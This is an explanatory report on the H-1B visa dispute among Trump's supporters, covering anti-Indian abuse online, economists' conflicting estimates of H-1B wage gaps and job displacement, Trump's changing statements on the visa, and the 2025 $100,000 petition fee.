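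The attacks were especially awkward for Indian Americans who had campaigned for Trump. Utsav Sanduja, who used to run the group Hindus for America First, described a "groundswell of hate" after the election against communities his organisation had "worked so hard to cultivate". He blamed "toxic influencers" who were not loyal to the Republican Party. His political action committee closed in early 2026. Trump's support among Indian American men under 40 fell from 40% in 2024 to 24% in Vaishnav and colleagues' survey, but most respondents also disliked his economic policies, so racism may not be the main reason.

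### Was the charge of racism a way to avoid the argument about jobs?

Restrictionists replied that their opponents called them racists to avoid discussing American jobs. Bannon insisted the fight had nothing to do with race.

They had some grounds for complaint, since Musk explained only later that the "contemptible fools" he wanted out of the party were racists. Researchers have also sometimes failed to separate racism from criticism of the programme. Naik and Chopra wrote that their search terms captured posts that "unequivocally and categorically" expressed racism, yet one of the terms was "H1B scam", and "scam" was Bannon's usual word for the programme. Some Indian Americans want restriction too. In the 2026 survey, two-thirds opposed the $100,000 fee that Trump placed on new H-1B petitions in September 2025, but a narrow majority of the Republicans among them supported it.

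The tech wing did address the argument about jobs. Musk accepted a large part of the restrictionists' economic case when he proposed a higher minimum salary. In an article that Asia Times republished, the writer Noah Smith described both arguments going on at once, with trolls attacking Indians as a group while a more serious discussion moved on to the H-1B. The racism was also real, and Loomer, who started the dispute, was calling Indians invaders on its second day.

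Concern about jobs also cannot explain hostility toward people who need no visa. The Network Contagion Research Institute found more than 2,000 anti-Indian posts in 2025 about Usha Vance, the California-born wife of the vice president. It also found that anti-Indian posts rose from the usual 50 to 100 a day to about 300 on 19 and 20 September 2025, when Trump announced the H-1B fee, even though restrictionists had just won much of what they wanted on the visa. According to American Kahani, most of the popular anti-Indian posts on those two days praised the order while abusing Indians.

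## Do H-1B workers replace Americans or add to the economy?

Both sides made claims about the labour market that economists can test. Musk spoke of a permanent shortage of engineers and of the top 0.1% of talent, while his opponents spoke of cheap labour, displaced Americans and workers tied to one employer. Much of the best evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and draws on government records that Bloomberg News obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The records show what employers offered to pay each worker they sponsored in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

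### The top 0.1%

According to the records, H-1B workers are well-educated, fairly ordinary professionals. Among petitions that listed a degree, 58% were for someone with a master's or higher, compared with 14% of US-born adults, according to the Hoover Institution. Almost half of the workers had studied computing, and another 21% had studied some other kind of engineering. The three most common job titles were all versions of "software engineer". The median salary in new petitions was about $92,000, according to *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to select H-1B workers by salary.

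The size of the program is another reason to doubt that H-1B workers are the top 0.1%. Up to 85,000 people can get a new visa under the limit each year, and to be the top 0.1%, they would have to come from a pool of 85 million. Until recently, the lottery also gave a brilliant applicant no better chance than an average one with the same level of degree.

Musk's 0.1% is wrong as a description of the H-1B programme. Some H-1B workers are exceptional. The records include a researcher with a doctorate whom OpenAI hired for $280,000, but the lottery turned away many similar applicants. In the institute's simulation, giving the visas to the best-paid applicants would have raised the median salary to $140,000. Salary is an imperfect measure of talent, since it also depends on age and city, but those factors probably do not explain a difference that large.

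### The four wage levels

The claim about cheap labour is harder to judge, partly because the law allows employers to pay H-1B workers less than the local median. The Department of Labor surveys pay in each occupation and area and uses the results to set four minimum wages. Hamm and Abouhasira (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that these minimums have stayed at roughly the same percentiles for more than 20 years. In March 2026 the department proposed raising all four, and EY's *US Department of Labor proposes rule to change computation of prevailing wages* (2026) lists the proposed percentiles.

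| Level | Seniority of the job | Current minimum | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Entry | 17th percentile | 34th percentile |
| II | Qualified | 34th percentile | 52nd percentile |
| III | Experienced | 50th percentile | 70th percentile |
| IV | Fully competent | 67th percentile | 88th percentile |

A wage at the 17th percentile is higher than what 17% of people in that occupation and area earn. Levels I and II are both below the median, so an employer that certifies a job at either level may legally pay less than the typical local wage.

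The wage level depends on the experience the job requires, not the experience of the person hired. Suppose that software developers in some city earn $95,000 at the 34th percentile and $115,000 at the median. A job there that requires a degree and two years' experience is Level II, so its prevailing wage is the 34th percentile. A company that hires a 40-year-old from abroad with fifteen years' experience for this job can meet the prevailing wage by paying $95,000, though an American with the same record might ask for $140,000. The company would have to pay more only if it paid its own similar American staff more, and a company that fills such jobs mainly with visa holders may have few similar Americans on staff.

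Amy Nice, an immigration specialist at the Institute for Progress, described this practice in a March 2026 article for the Hoover Institution. She wrote that firms with a large share of staff on H-1B visas are more likely than others to recruit older, experienced workers directly from abroad. The rule lets those firms sell the work for less than it would cost to hire Americans with similar experience.

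The U.S. Department of Labor denies very few of the forms on which employers promise to pay the prevailing wage. In fiscal 2025 it processed 594,819 and denied 3,921, less than 1%, according to its *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2025).

Critics on the left and right both cite the low wage levels of H-1B positions. Daniel Costa and Ron Hira, writing for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, found that employers certified 60% of H-1B positions at wage levels below the local median in 2019. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking the H-1B Visa Program* reports that most positions pay below the median and only one in six reaches the top wage level.

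These figures show that the rules are loose, but not that most H-1B workers earn less than similar Americans. Half of all workers in any occupation earn less than its median, and beginners usually do. The Hoover Institution notes that the median age of lottery winners was 31, against 42 for the American working-age population. The wage level sets only a minimum, and many employers pay far more. The Institute for Progress found a surgeon certified at Level I with a salary of $300,000 and a landscape architect certified at Level IV with a salary of $36,090.

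Under the proposed rule, the Level II wage would rise to just above the median, so employers could pay less than the median only for entry-level jobs. The Labor Department wants to weaken the incentive to replace Americans with low-wage visa holders, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa* (2026). The rule had reached its final White House review by 12 November 2026 (Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026)).

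### Outsourcing firms and technology companies

In fiscal 2024, H-1B workers in computer-related jobs earned an average of $136,000 and a median of $125,000, according to government data reported by the National Foundation for American Policy. Both figures are well above the $92,000 median for new lottery winners, probably because the government data also includes people renewing their visas, who have more experience.

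The averages combine two kinds of business. Technology companies such as Google and Meta mostly hire H-1B workers to build their own products. Outsourcing firms such as Infosys and Wipro supply staff and computer services to other companies, and they win contracts largely by charging less than the client would spend on its own employees.

George Borjas, a Harvard economist long sceptical of the benefits of immigration, published the most detailed comparison of individual sponsors in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (2026). He matched the Bloomberg records with census data on US-born graduates in private-sector jobs. The last column below compares H-1B workers with Americans of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. Borjas reports the wage gaps in log points, which can make large shortfalls look bigger than they are, so the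 table converts them to percentages.

| Sponsor | New H-1B workers, fiscal 2021–24 | Average salary (2025 dollars) | Pay relative to similar Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technology companies* | | | |
| Amazon.com Services | 13,301 | $150,000 | 19% more |
| Google | 5,179 | $166,800 | About the same |
| Microsoft | 4,271 | $150,400 | 7% less |
| Meta | 3,944 | $171,500 | 13% more |
| Apple | 2,609 | $173,500 | 8% less |
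| Tesla | 1,036 | $137,000 | 4% less |
| *Outsourcing firms* | | | |
| Infosys | 10,198 | $96,900 | 16% less |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 7,938 | $98,400 | 19% less |
| Cognizant | 6,308 | $103,400 | 13% less |
| Wipro | 3,436 | $92,900 | 33% less |
| HCL | 2,828 | $101,800 | 30% less |
| *All firms outside the 25 largest* | 253,457 | $114,100 | 17% less |

Bernie Sanders was right that Tesla had H-1B accountants on $58,000, but they were not typical. According to Tesla's figures, the average new H-1B worker there earned more than twice that, and only slightly less than a similar American.

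The large outsourcers fit the critics' description much better. They also tend to benefit from the wage levels. The Institute for Progress found that they mostly sponsor mid-career staff in routine jobs and certify them at Levels II and III despite low salaries. In its simulation, the government's September 2025 proposal to weight the lottery by wage level would have given them about 8% more visas. Ranking applicants by actual salary would have cut their visas by more than 60%.

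But the seven largest outsourcers account for only about a tenth of the new workers in Borjas's data. Almost three-quarters went to firms outside the top 25, and the median sponsor hired one H-1B worker in four years. Borjas found a large pay gap at these firms too, and concluded that low pay is normal except at a few of the biggest technology companies.

That conclusion may be too strong, because his comparison doesn't adjust for employer size, and small companies usually pay everyone less. Nice instead reports that at firms that depend heavily on H-1B workers, the median H-1B worker earned about $9,700 a year less than similar Americans, while at all other firms the median H-1B worker earned about $2,600 more. Across the whole programme, she finds that 53.6% of H-1B workers earn less than the median for Americans with the same education, experience, occupation and location. If employers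 paid the two groups identically, that figure would be 50%.

### How the same records show both high and low pay

H-1B workers can look well paid or underpaid in Borjas's data, depending on whom they are compared with. He started with 343,606 new H-1B workers and 581,868 US-born graduates, all aged 21 to 50 and working full-time, then made the comparison stricter in steps.

| Americans in the comparison | H-1B workers' pay |
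|---|---|
| All US-born graduates in the sample | 4% more |
| Those in the same metropolitan area | 6% less |
| Also the same education, age and sex | 2% less |
| Also the same occupation | 13% less |
| Also the same industry | 14% less |

The first comparison overstates how well H-1B workers are paid relative to Americans, because 44% of the H-1B workers but only 15% of the Americans work in five high-paying cities: New York, Dallas, San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco. Comparing people in the same city corrects for this.

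Matching education, age and sex then shrinks the gap, because the adjustments for age and education have opposite effects. H-1B workers are younger than the Americans, which could be expected to lower their pay, but more of them have master's degrees, which could be expected to raise it.

Occupation makes the biggest difference. Software developers are 38% of the H-1B group and 4% of the Americans, who include many nurses and accountants. An H-1B developer may well earn more than an American accountant but less than an American developer in the same office.

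Average pay also obscures differences by age. Ozimek and He, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared H-1B workers with Americans of the same age. At 22 and 23, the H-1B workers earned over 20% more than the Americans. The gap shrank with age, and from about 34 the H-1B workers earned less. Most of the younger workers had been students in the United States. The older ones more often came straight from abroad to work for large outsourcers, the practice Nice described.

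Defenders of the visa correctly point out that the median H-1B worker earned $120,000 in 2024, while He and Ozimek put the median for US-born workers at $67,000. That gap is relevant to whether immigrants pay enough in taxes to cover the public services they use. But critics are also correct that the average H-1B worker earns less than an American doing the same job in the same city. The argument about cheap labour should rest on this same-job comparison, because an employer who needs a developer will not consider hiring an accountant instead.

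### The argument over Borjas's estimate

Borjas's main estimate is a gap of about 15%. The first version of his paper, in February 2026, put it at 16%, and other economists quickly attacked it. The argument mattered politically because Borjas had been a senior economist on the White House Council of Economic Advisers for most of 2025, when the administration created its $100,000 H-1B fee. The paper estimated how large a fee employers would be willing to pay.

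He and Ozimek put the gap at about 5%. They objected mainly that Borjas had compared several years of H-1B salaries with American pay from 2023 alone, during a period of high inflation. They also pointed out that Borjas had matched H-1B workers by where they worked with Americans by where they lived, although many Americans commute from cheaper areas.

Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, reduced the estimated wage gap to 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Besides criticising the same two choices, he objected that Borjas had assumed that workers whose records listed no degree had only a bachelor's, and had compared new hires with Americans who had been in their jobs for more than six years on average.

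Clemens then argued that even 1.2% was too high. The H-1B records show only base salary, while the American figures include bonuses, company stock and second jobs. He estimated that these add more than 7% to base pay, which would mean that H-1B workers earn about 6% more than similar Americans.

Borjas revised the paper in March. He accepted that the neighbourhoods were too small and used metropolitan areas instead. He also limited the Americans to private-sector workers and used four years of their pay. These changes hardly affected the gap. Borjas also answered the other points in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*. Leaving out workers with no recorded degree made little difference, and allowing for time in the job reduced the gap only to 12.6%.

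Borjas has the better case on inflation. A worker who won the lottery in March 2023 could not start before October and earned most of the first year's salary in 2024. Ozimek and He compared that salary with survey data on American earnings from 2022 and 2023, when prices and wages were lower, which made the H-1B workers look better paid than they were.

Clemens has the better case on bonuses and stock, which Borjas's list of revisions doesn't address. Borjas did show that second jobs don't matter much. Subtracting Clemens's 7% from Borjas's 12.6% would leave a gap of 5 or 6%.

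Another of Borjas's tests avoids the problem because it uses the same survey, which counts bonuses, for both groups. He used age at arrival, occupation and industry to pick out recent immigrants who probably had H-1B visas. They earned 8% less than similar Americans under a loose definition of a likely H-1B worker and 14% less under a strict one. Under the loose definition, the gap was 14% for people one year after arrival and 2% for those six years after arrival. Some of these people will have had other visas, so the test is approximate.

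Earlier research was just as divided. Clemens notes that studies based on surveys tended to find that H-1B workers earned as much as similar Americans or more, while those based on payroll or government records tended to find that they earned at least 10% less. One payroll study of a large accounting firm found that new H-1B workers earned about 10% less than comparable Americans.

H-1B workers probably earn slightly less on average than comparable Americans, by a margin smaller than Borjas's 15%, though Clemens could be right that there is no gap. The claim that the H-1B supplies cheap labour is well supported for the large outsourcers but wrong for Amazon's main American business and Meta. The evidence conflicts for the thousands of small sponsors.

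### Are H-1B workers tied to one employer?

H-1B workers can change employers if the new employer petitions for them, but relatively few do. Borjas counted 63,865 who changed employers in fiscal 2024, or 9.4% of an estimated 680,000. The annual rate for similarly educated workers in general is 20 to 25%, but that figure may include people who left a job without starting another, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.

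Workers who can't easily leave their jobs tend to earn less, because their employer has less reason to match outside offers. Borjas compares the visa to a non-compete agreement, which stops an employee from joining a rival, and cites research that such agreements reduce wages by 4 to 14%. If the visa has a similar effect, it could explain much of the remaining gap.

The long wait for a green card gives many Indian workers another reason to stay with their employers. Still, H-1B workers are not entirely stuck, since more than 60,000 of them changed employers in one year.

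### Two lottery studies with different answers

Companies that sponsor H-1B workers often grow faster than companies that don't, but this is weak evidence that the workers cause the growth, because growing companies are more likely to need foreign staff. Economists can avoid this problem by comparing companies that won the visa lottery with companies that lost. Both groups wanted the visas, so the lottery result should account for most of the later differences between them.

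*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) used tax records to follow about 2,750 firms that entered the H-1B lotteries of 2005 and 2006. For each extra visa a firm won, it employed about 1.5 fewer other workers, so its total staff shrank by about half a person even counting the H-1B worker. The visas had no significant effect on patents.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. It used census records on about 20,000 firms to study the 2007 lottery, in which employers filed 123,480 applications for 65,000 visas. Each lottery win increased a firm's total staff by 0.83 workers, and the effect lasted at least five years. Most of the additional workers had no college degree. Firms that won all the visas they applied for were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive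 than firms that won none.

Mahajan and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from which firms were in each lottery. In 2005 and 2006, the government accepted petitions in order of arrival until it reached the limit, then held a lottery only among those that arrived on the last day. Many firms in that lottery had already received visas that season. In the main 2005 lottery, 63% had at least one, and the average was almost 19. In 2007, petitions exceeded the limit immediately, so every firm depended on the lottery.

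Doran and colleagues therefore mostly measured what happens when a firm that already has H-1B workers gets another, while Mahajan and colleagues also included firms that would have none if they lost the visa lottery. A company with 19 foreign engineers can probably use a twentieth in place of someone else, but a small start-up that cannot hire the only engineer it wanted may have to abandon a project. Mahajan and colleagues found that firms with fewer than ten employees grew by a full worker for each visa, which supports this explanation.

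The two studies' results are also closer than they look. In a check on the 2007 lottery, Doran and colleagues estimated that each visa increased a firm's total staff by 0.36, and Mahajan and colleagues' estimate falls within that figure's margin of error. Mahajan and colleagues had weaker data for 2007 because they had to infer how many visas each firm applied for. But they repeated the study with the 2020 lottery, where they could see every registration, and again found that firms that won visas grew.

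### Do Americans lose their jobs?

The 1.5 workers in the first study were not necessarily Americans. Tax records don't show where people were born, but estimates by Doran and colleagues suggest that the workers who lost out were mainly other immigrants. Mahajan and colleagues, who had data on birthplace, estimated that each win increased the number of US-born graduates at a firm by 0.1. That is not distinguishable from zero, but they could largely rule out a loss of more than 0.1. Neither team found that H-1B workers reduced the number of Americans at the firms that sponsored them.

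Some Americans at those firms did lose out. Young US-born graduates who had already worked at a winning firm for some time saw their pay fall by 5% compared with similar people at losing firms, and were 3.6% more likely to leave. They were probably the easiest to replace with a new H-1B worker. Recently hired young graduates gained 4 to 5%, and workers without degrees gained 3%. The graduates who lost out were a small share of the staff, but their experience fits what the critics describe.

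Both studies also miss the most notorious kind of displacement, in which a company closes its computer department and gives the work to an outsourcer that employs H-1B workers. The Americans lose their jobs at the client company, so a study of sponsoring firms would record only that the outsourcer had grown. The Heritage Foundation (2025) notes that employers have often asked the Americans to train their replacements. It is unclear how many people have lost jobs this way, but the law usually allows it, since most sponsors don't have to look for an American first.

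Studies of whole occupations and cities capture some of these wider effects. In *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (2018), John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales modeled the American economy from 1994 to 2001. They estimated that without the immigration of those years, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. In the model, other Americans gained because technology became cheaper and the industry produced more. Many of the Americans missing from computer science had taken other careers, so the employment estimate is not a count of layoffs. The results depend on the model's assumptions, including that immigrants increase innovation.

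*STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in U.S. Cities* (2015), by Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber, reached a more positive conclusion after comparing 219 cities between 1990 and 2010. Where the share of workers who were foreign scientists and engineers rose by one percentage point, wages grew 7 to 8 percentage points more for US-born college graduates and 3 to 4 points more for other US-born workers.

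Those are very large effects for a small change in the workforce. Peri and his co-authors tried to isolate the effect of immigration using data on where foreign scientists lived in 1980, before the H-1B existed. Borjas objects to this kind of study in general because H-1B workers don't settle at random, so it is hard to tell whether they made a city prosper or moved to one that was already prospering. Research on patents has the same problem. Studies comparing cities have tended to find that the H-1B increases patenting, while Doran and colleagues, who used the visa lottery, found no significant effect. Later lottery studies have had conflicting results.

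Whether an H-1B worker replaces an American depends heavily on the employer. Many sponsors, especially small ones, grow when they get a visa and keep their American staff, so it is wrong to say as a general rule that each H-1B worker takes an American's job. Displacement does happen, and it is most likely where an outsourcer takes over work that Americans were already doing.

### Is there a permanent shortage of engineers?

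Defenders of the visa often point to employer demand. For fiscal 2026, about 57,600 employers registered roughly 336,000 people for 85,000 places, by Nice's figures. That shows a shortage of visas. As Borjas points out, employers would also want more H-1B workers than they can get if those workers were cheaper than Americans, or more productive for the same pay.

Pay is a better test of whether there is a shortage, because companies that could not find enough engineers would compete for the ones available, and salaries would rise quickly. Pay in software occupations rose 18.7% between 2020 and 2023, while prices rose 15.1%, according to He and Ozimek. After inflation, pay rose about 3% in three years that included a hiring boom. Immigration may have kept the increase down, but such a small rise does not suggest the "dire" shortage Musk described. Hira, one of the visa's best-known critics,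 also concluded in 2022 that there was no widespread or lasting shortage of workers in science and technology, a finding the Heritage Foundation quotes.

Particular employers can still struggle to find the people they need. Mahajan and colleagues found that the smallest firms did not make up for a visa lost in the lottery with other staff, which suggests they could not easily hire someone equivalent. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* links losing the lottery to lower survival among young technology companies. Larger firms were much better at finding alternatives.

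Musk's claim of a permanent, economy-wide shortage is therefore unsupported. His narrower claim about the top 0.1% may be true, since every company wants more exceptional engineers than it can find, but that would be true no matter how many engineers the country had.

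## Which side did Trump take?

Trump first commented on the dispute on 28 December 2024, five days after Loomer's first attack on Krishnan. He told the *New York Post* that he had "always been in favor of the visas". This was untrue, as he had attacked the H-1B in his first campaign and restricted it in his first term. But he had also praised skilled immigrants several times, so both wings of his coalition could quote him to support their position.

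### Reversals in the 2016 campaign

At a Republican debate in October 2015, a moderator asked Trump whether he supported H-1B visas. He replied that people should come legally and that visas were fine "if we need people", as NDTV later recounted. His campaign took a much harder line on its website, arguing that more visas for skilled workers would "decimate American workers".

Megyn Kelly of Fox News asked Trump about the contradiction at a debate in Detroit on 3 March 2016. "I'm changing," he said. "We need highly skilled people in this country." He complained that graduates of Harvard and Stanford wanted to stay but got "shoved out", and said he was "softening" the position on his website.

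Trump reversed himself within hours. *Statement by Donald J. Trump on Position on Visas* (Trump, 2016) said that the H-1B was "neither high-skilled nor immigration" and that employers used it to replace Americans at lower pay. The Los Angeles Times' *Donald Trump flips back* reported this as a promise to end the visa programme "forever", but the statement's wording was narrower. Trump promised to end "the use of the H-1B as a cheap labor program" and to make employers hire Americans first, both of which he could have done while keeping the visa for well-paid specialists.

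A week later, in Miami, he did call for abolishing the H-1B. The moderators had raised Disney, which laid off 250 technology workers in Orlando and had some of them train their foreign replacements. Trump called the H-1B "very, very bad for workers" and said "we should end it", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Republican Candidates Debate in Miami, Florida* (2016). He also wanted to stop issuing green cards to foreign workers for at least a year, maybe two.

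In the same answer, Trump admitted that he used the H-1B himself and said he "shouldn't be allowed to use it". He argued that a businessman has to take whatever advantages the law offers, and that his experience made him the best person to change the rules. He made a similar argument to the Associated Press about the J-1, an exchange-visitor visa his businesses had used to hire foreign students. He said he would treat it differently as president than he had as an employer (PBS).

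### Restrictions in the first term

On 18 April 2017 Trump signed an order called "Buy American and Hire American". In it, he told three cabinet secretaries and the attorney general to suggest reforms so that H-1B visas would go to the "most-skilled or highest-paid" applicants, according to the White House text. The order did not change the lottery or the annual limit, and it included no request for fewer visas. Biden revoked it in January 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

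In June 2020, with unemployment at 13.3%, Trump went much further and barred most new holders of H-1B visas, L visas, some J visas and H-2B visas for seasonal workers from entering the country until the end of the year. The ban did not apply to people who were already in the United States or had a valid visa, or to workers essential to the food supply. Officials could also exempt anyone whose entry they judged to be in the national interest.

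Trump justified the ban as an emergency measure. He wrote in *Proclamation 10052* (The American Presidency Project, 2020) that more than 20 million Americans had lost jobs in industries where employers were asking for H-1B and L workers. But he also wrote that "under ordinary circumstances" a properly run programme for temporary workers could benefit the economy. He probably would not have added that if he still thought the H-1B should not exist.

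In August 2020, Trump met with employees of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company that had planned to lay off more than 200 American workers and replace them with cheaper foreign ones. He said H-1B visas should be for "top, highly paid talent" and not an "inexpensive labor program" (White House). The higher salary floor that Musk proposed in December 2024 would have served the same purpose.

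### A green card with every diploma

In June 2024 Trump was a guest on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks hosts with three other technology investors. He said foreign graduates of American colleges should get a green card "automatically as part of your diploma". He included people who had spent two years at a junior college, and promised to deal with the problem on his first day in office. ABC News' *Trump proposes green cards for foreign grads of US colleges* noted that the proposal could give green cards to hundreds of thousands of people.

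Taken literally, Trump's promise was far more generous than anything Krishnan is known to have proposed. Krishnan's change would have kept the annual limit on green cards, while Trump's would have required Congress to raise the limit to several times its level or exempt graduates from it. In December, Loomer accused Krishnan of wanting green cards without restriction, but Trump had come closer to calling for that six months earlier.

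Trump's campaign quickly narrowed his offer of an automatic green card for every graduate. On 21 June his spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said it would cover only graduates who had passed the strictest vetting and would not drive down Americans' pay (Ibssa and Kim (2024), in *Trump proposes giving green cards to all noncitizen college graduates*). The vetting would exclude communists, "radical Islamists" and people likely to depend on public money, among others, and the government would keep only "the most skilled graduates". The Washington Times (2024) compared the clarification to the one his campaign issued after the Detroit debate in 2016.

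Neither version became policy. Fortune (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, the promise "never came to pass" and the administration was instead trying to remove many foreign students or keep them out. PolitiFact rates the promise "Stalled" in *Give green cards to people on student visas*.

### The *New York Post* interview

"I've been a believer in H-1B," Trump told the *Post* on 28 December. "I have used it many times. It's a great program." He did not appear to address whether he would change the number of visas or the rules for using them, according to ABC News' *Trump appears to side with Musk, tech allies*, an Associated Press report.

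News organisations disagreed about how clearly Trump had sided with Musk. Reuters reported that he had done so and "fully backs" the H-1B visa programme (West Hawaii Today's *Trump sides with Elon Musk in H-1B visa debate* (2024)). The Associated Press wrote that he "appears" to be siding with Musk. *The New York Times* suggested he might have confused matters, because his businesses mostly used other visas. Its report, carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Trump weighs in on immigrant visa debate but offers little clarity* (2024), said his transition team did not answer repeated questions about which visas he meant. When asked earlier for his position on work visas, the team had sent the text of a 2020 speech praising American citizens for building the country.

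When an X user wrote that Trump had come out in favour of the visas, Musk replied, "indeed". The next day Trump rejected the suggestion that he was under Musk's influence but did not clarify his position on the visas, according to Semafor.

On New Year's Eve, a reporter at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort, asked Trump why he had changed his mind on H-1B visas. "I didn't change my mind," he said. "I've always felt we have to have the most competent people in our country." He added that "we need a lot of people coming in" because the country was going to have more jobs than ever (Shaw, 2025, *Trump says he's not changed his mind on H-1B visas*). The reporter objected that he had changed his position (Mediaite, *‘You Changed Your Position!’ Reporter Confronts Trump Outside New Year’s Party*).

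The reporter was right that Trump had changed his position. Check Your Fact's *Did President Trump ‘Never’ Change His Mind About H1-B Visas?* (2025) noted that he appeared to have softened his stance, and his earlier call in Miami to end the programme is enough to show the change. Trump's second sentence is easier to defend, because he had said since at least 2015 that the country should admit people it needed, even while he attacked the visa that many of them used.

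### Which visas did Trump's businesses use?

Trump also told the *Post* that he had "many H-1B visas on my properties". Federal records do not support this for recent years. *The New York Times* found that his companies had filed only a dozen H-1B applications since 2019 and later withdrew most of them, which were for quality control managers.

Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs Truth Social, filed the most recent application in 2022, for a product data analyst at $65,000 a year. The company said that it had never hired an H-1B worker and that new managers had "swiftly terminated the process" when they learned of it. A Labor Department spokeswoman said the department had no record of a request to withdraw the application (Fortune (2024)).

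His companies relied far more on two visas with similar names, the H-2A for farm workers and the H-2B for other seasonal workers. Neither is meant for jobs that need a degree. Between 2003 and 2017 the government approved more than 1,000 H-2 workers for Trump's companies, including cooks, housekeepers and waiters at Mar-a-Lago. In late 2024 his Virginia winery was looking for 31 foreign vineyard workers at $15.81 an hour.

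Trump's businesses continued to seek foreign workers after he returned to office, requesting 184 H-2A and H-2B workers in 2025, their highest total so far, according to The Independent's *Trump Organization asked for foreign visas for nearly 200 workers* (2025). Job orders for his West Palm Beach golf club included six kitchen workers and 12 servers (CREW's *Trump businesses seek to hire more foreign workers*).

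Trump may have used the H-1B more in earlier years, which the count from 2019 would not include. Fortune wrote that he "never hid" having used it before he became president. A Reuters analysis of foreign workers his companies had sought since 2000 found applications for an assistant hotel manager, a banquet manager and an assistant golf-course superintendent (The Washington Times (2015)). Some of those jobs might have qualified for an H-1B, but most of the roughly 1,100 workers in the analysis were service staff and labourers.

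Trump made it fairly clear that he was confusing the H-1B and H-2B visas on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. "I know the program very well," he told reporters, saying he had used it for "maître d's", wine experts and "even waiters—high-quality waiters". A waiter's job does not normally require a degree, so it would not qualify for an H-1B. He had named the two visas separately in Miami in 2016, so he had known at some point that they were different.

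### "Both sides of the argument"

The reporter that day had asked Trump whether he wanted to keep H-1B visas or get rid of them. "I like both sides of the argument," he answered, according to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project, but he then argued for keeping the visas. He said that Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank, who were with him, needed engineers. The country had to let in "really competent people", he said, "and we do that through the H-1" programme.

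This committed him to more than the *Post* interview had. Even if he had been thinking of waiters in December, he was now talking about engineers and the visa that technology companies use to hire them. He also said that the newcomers would train Americans who lacked their qualifications, and that the businesses they helped expand would take "care of everybody".

Trump defended the H-1B visa again in an interview with Laura Ingraham that Fox News broadcast on 11 November 2025. By then he had imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions. Ingraham, who was worried about wages, asked whether his administration would reduce the number of visas. "I agree," he said, "but you also do have to bring in talent." When she said the country had plenty of talented people, he replied, "No, you don't." He said unemployed people could not go straight into a factory and make missiles, and he mentioned the September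 immigration raid on a Hyundai site in Georgia (Judd).

What Trump said in his interview with Ingraham was close to what he had said in January, before the H-1B fee, though Rogelberg (2025), in *Trump, who slapped an extra $100,000 on the H-1B visa*, wrote that Trump appeared to have changed his position since the fee. Trump's examples in the interview were about manufacturing, while most H-1B workers are in computing. He also told Ingraham that "people have to learn", which suggests he saw foreign workers partly as a stopgap until Americans had the skills.

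### Did Musk win?

Trump sided with Musk on keeping the H-1B visa. Bannon wanted to abolish it, as Trump had in Miami. But Trump defended the visa in December 2024, January 2025 and November 2025, the last time to an interviewer who plainly wanted a different answer.

Musk won little else. Trump did not promise a higher limit or a faster process in any of these statements, and he did not take up Krishnan's proposal on country caps. When Trump announced the $100,000 fee in September 2025, Musk was quiet, as Roytburg noted, even though he had promised to go to war for the programme. The two men had fallen out badly that summer and had only just appeared together again, at the funeral of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, so Musk may have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to visas.

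Trump may instead have been speaking as an employer who had long relied on foreign staff. That would explain why he mentioned waiters, and why he talked about competent people "at all levels" when the rest of the debate was about engineers. But his experience as an employer is a poor guide to his policy. In 2016 he told voters that he would not govern as he had done business, and in 2020 he kept his word at least by suspending the H-2B visa, which his own resorts depended on.

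Trump's statements best support the view that he committed himself to keeping the H-1B and to almost nothing else. In 2017 and 2020, he described wanting a programme for highly paid workers that employers could not use to save money. That aim is consistent with both calling the H-1B "a great program" in December and making it $100,000 more expensive the following September.

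## What happened to skilled-worker visas after the dispute?

Trump made his first big change to the H-1B almost nine months after the dispute. On 19 September 2025, he signed Proclamation 10973, which required employers to pay $100,000 with many new H-1B petitions. Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that employers had typically paid about $2,000 to $5,000 before. The new payment was also larger than the median salary in new petitions, about $92,000.

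### The legal basis

The president has no general power to set visa fees, so Trump imposed the payment through a restriction on entry to the country. *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), published in the Federal Register, barred H-1B workers from entering unless the payment came with their petition. The order took effect on 21 September 2025 and would expire after twelve months unless he extended it.

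Trump relied on two sections of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Section 212(f) lets the president suspend or restrict the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds "detrimental to the interests of the United States". Section 215(a) makes it unlawful to enter except under the rules and limits he prescribes. He had used the same sections in June 2020 to keep most new H-1B workers out. In 2025, however, employers could pay for an exception, and the lawsuits that followed were mostly about whether the president may charge for one.

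### Who had to pay

The proclamation's literal wording seemed to cover anyone entering on an H-1B after 21 September, including current visa holders who were abroad. Banks and technology companies spent that weekend trying to find out what it meant for their staff. Officials then narrowed its scope. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) said that the proclamation applied only to petitions filed after it took effect and that no visas had been revoked. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) confirmed that new petitions from the 2026 lottery would be covered.

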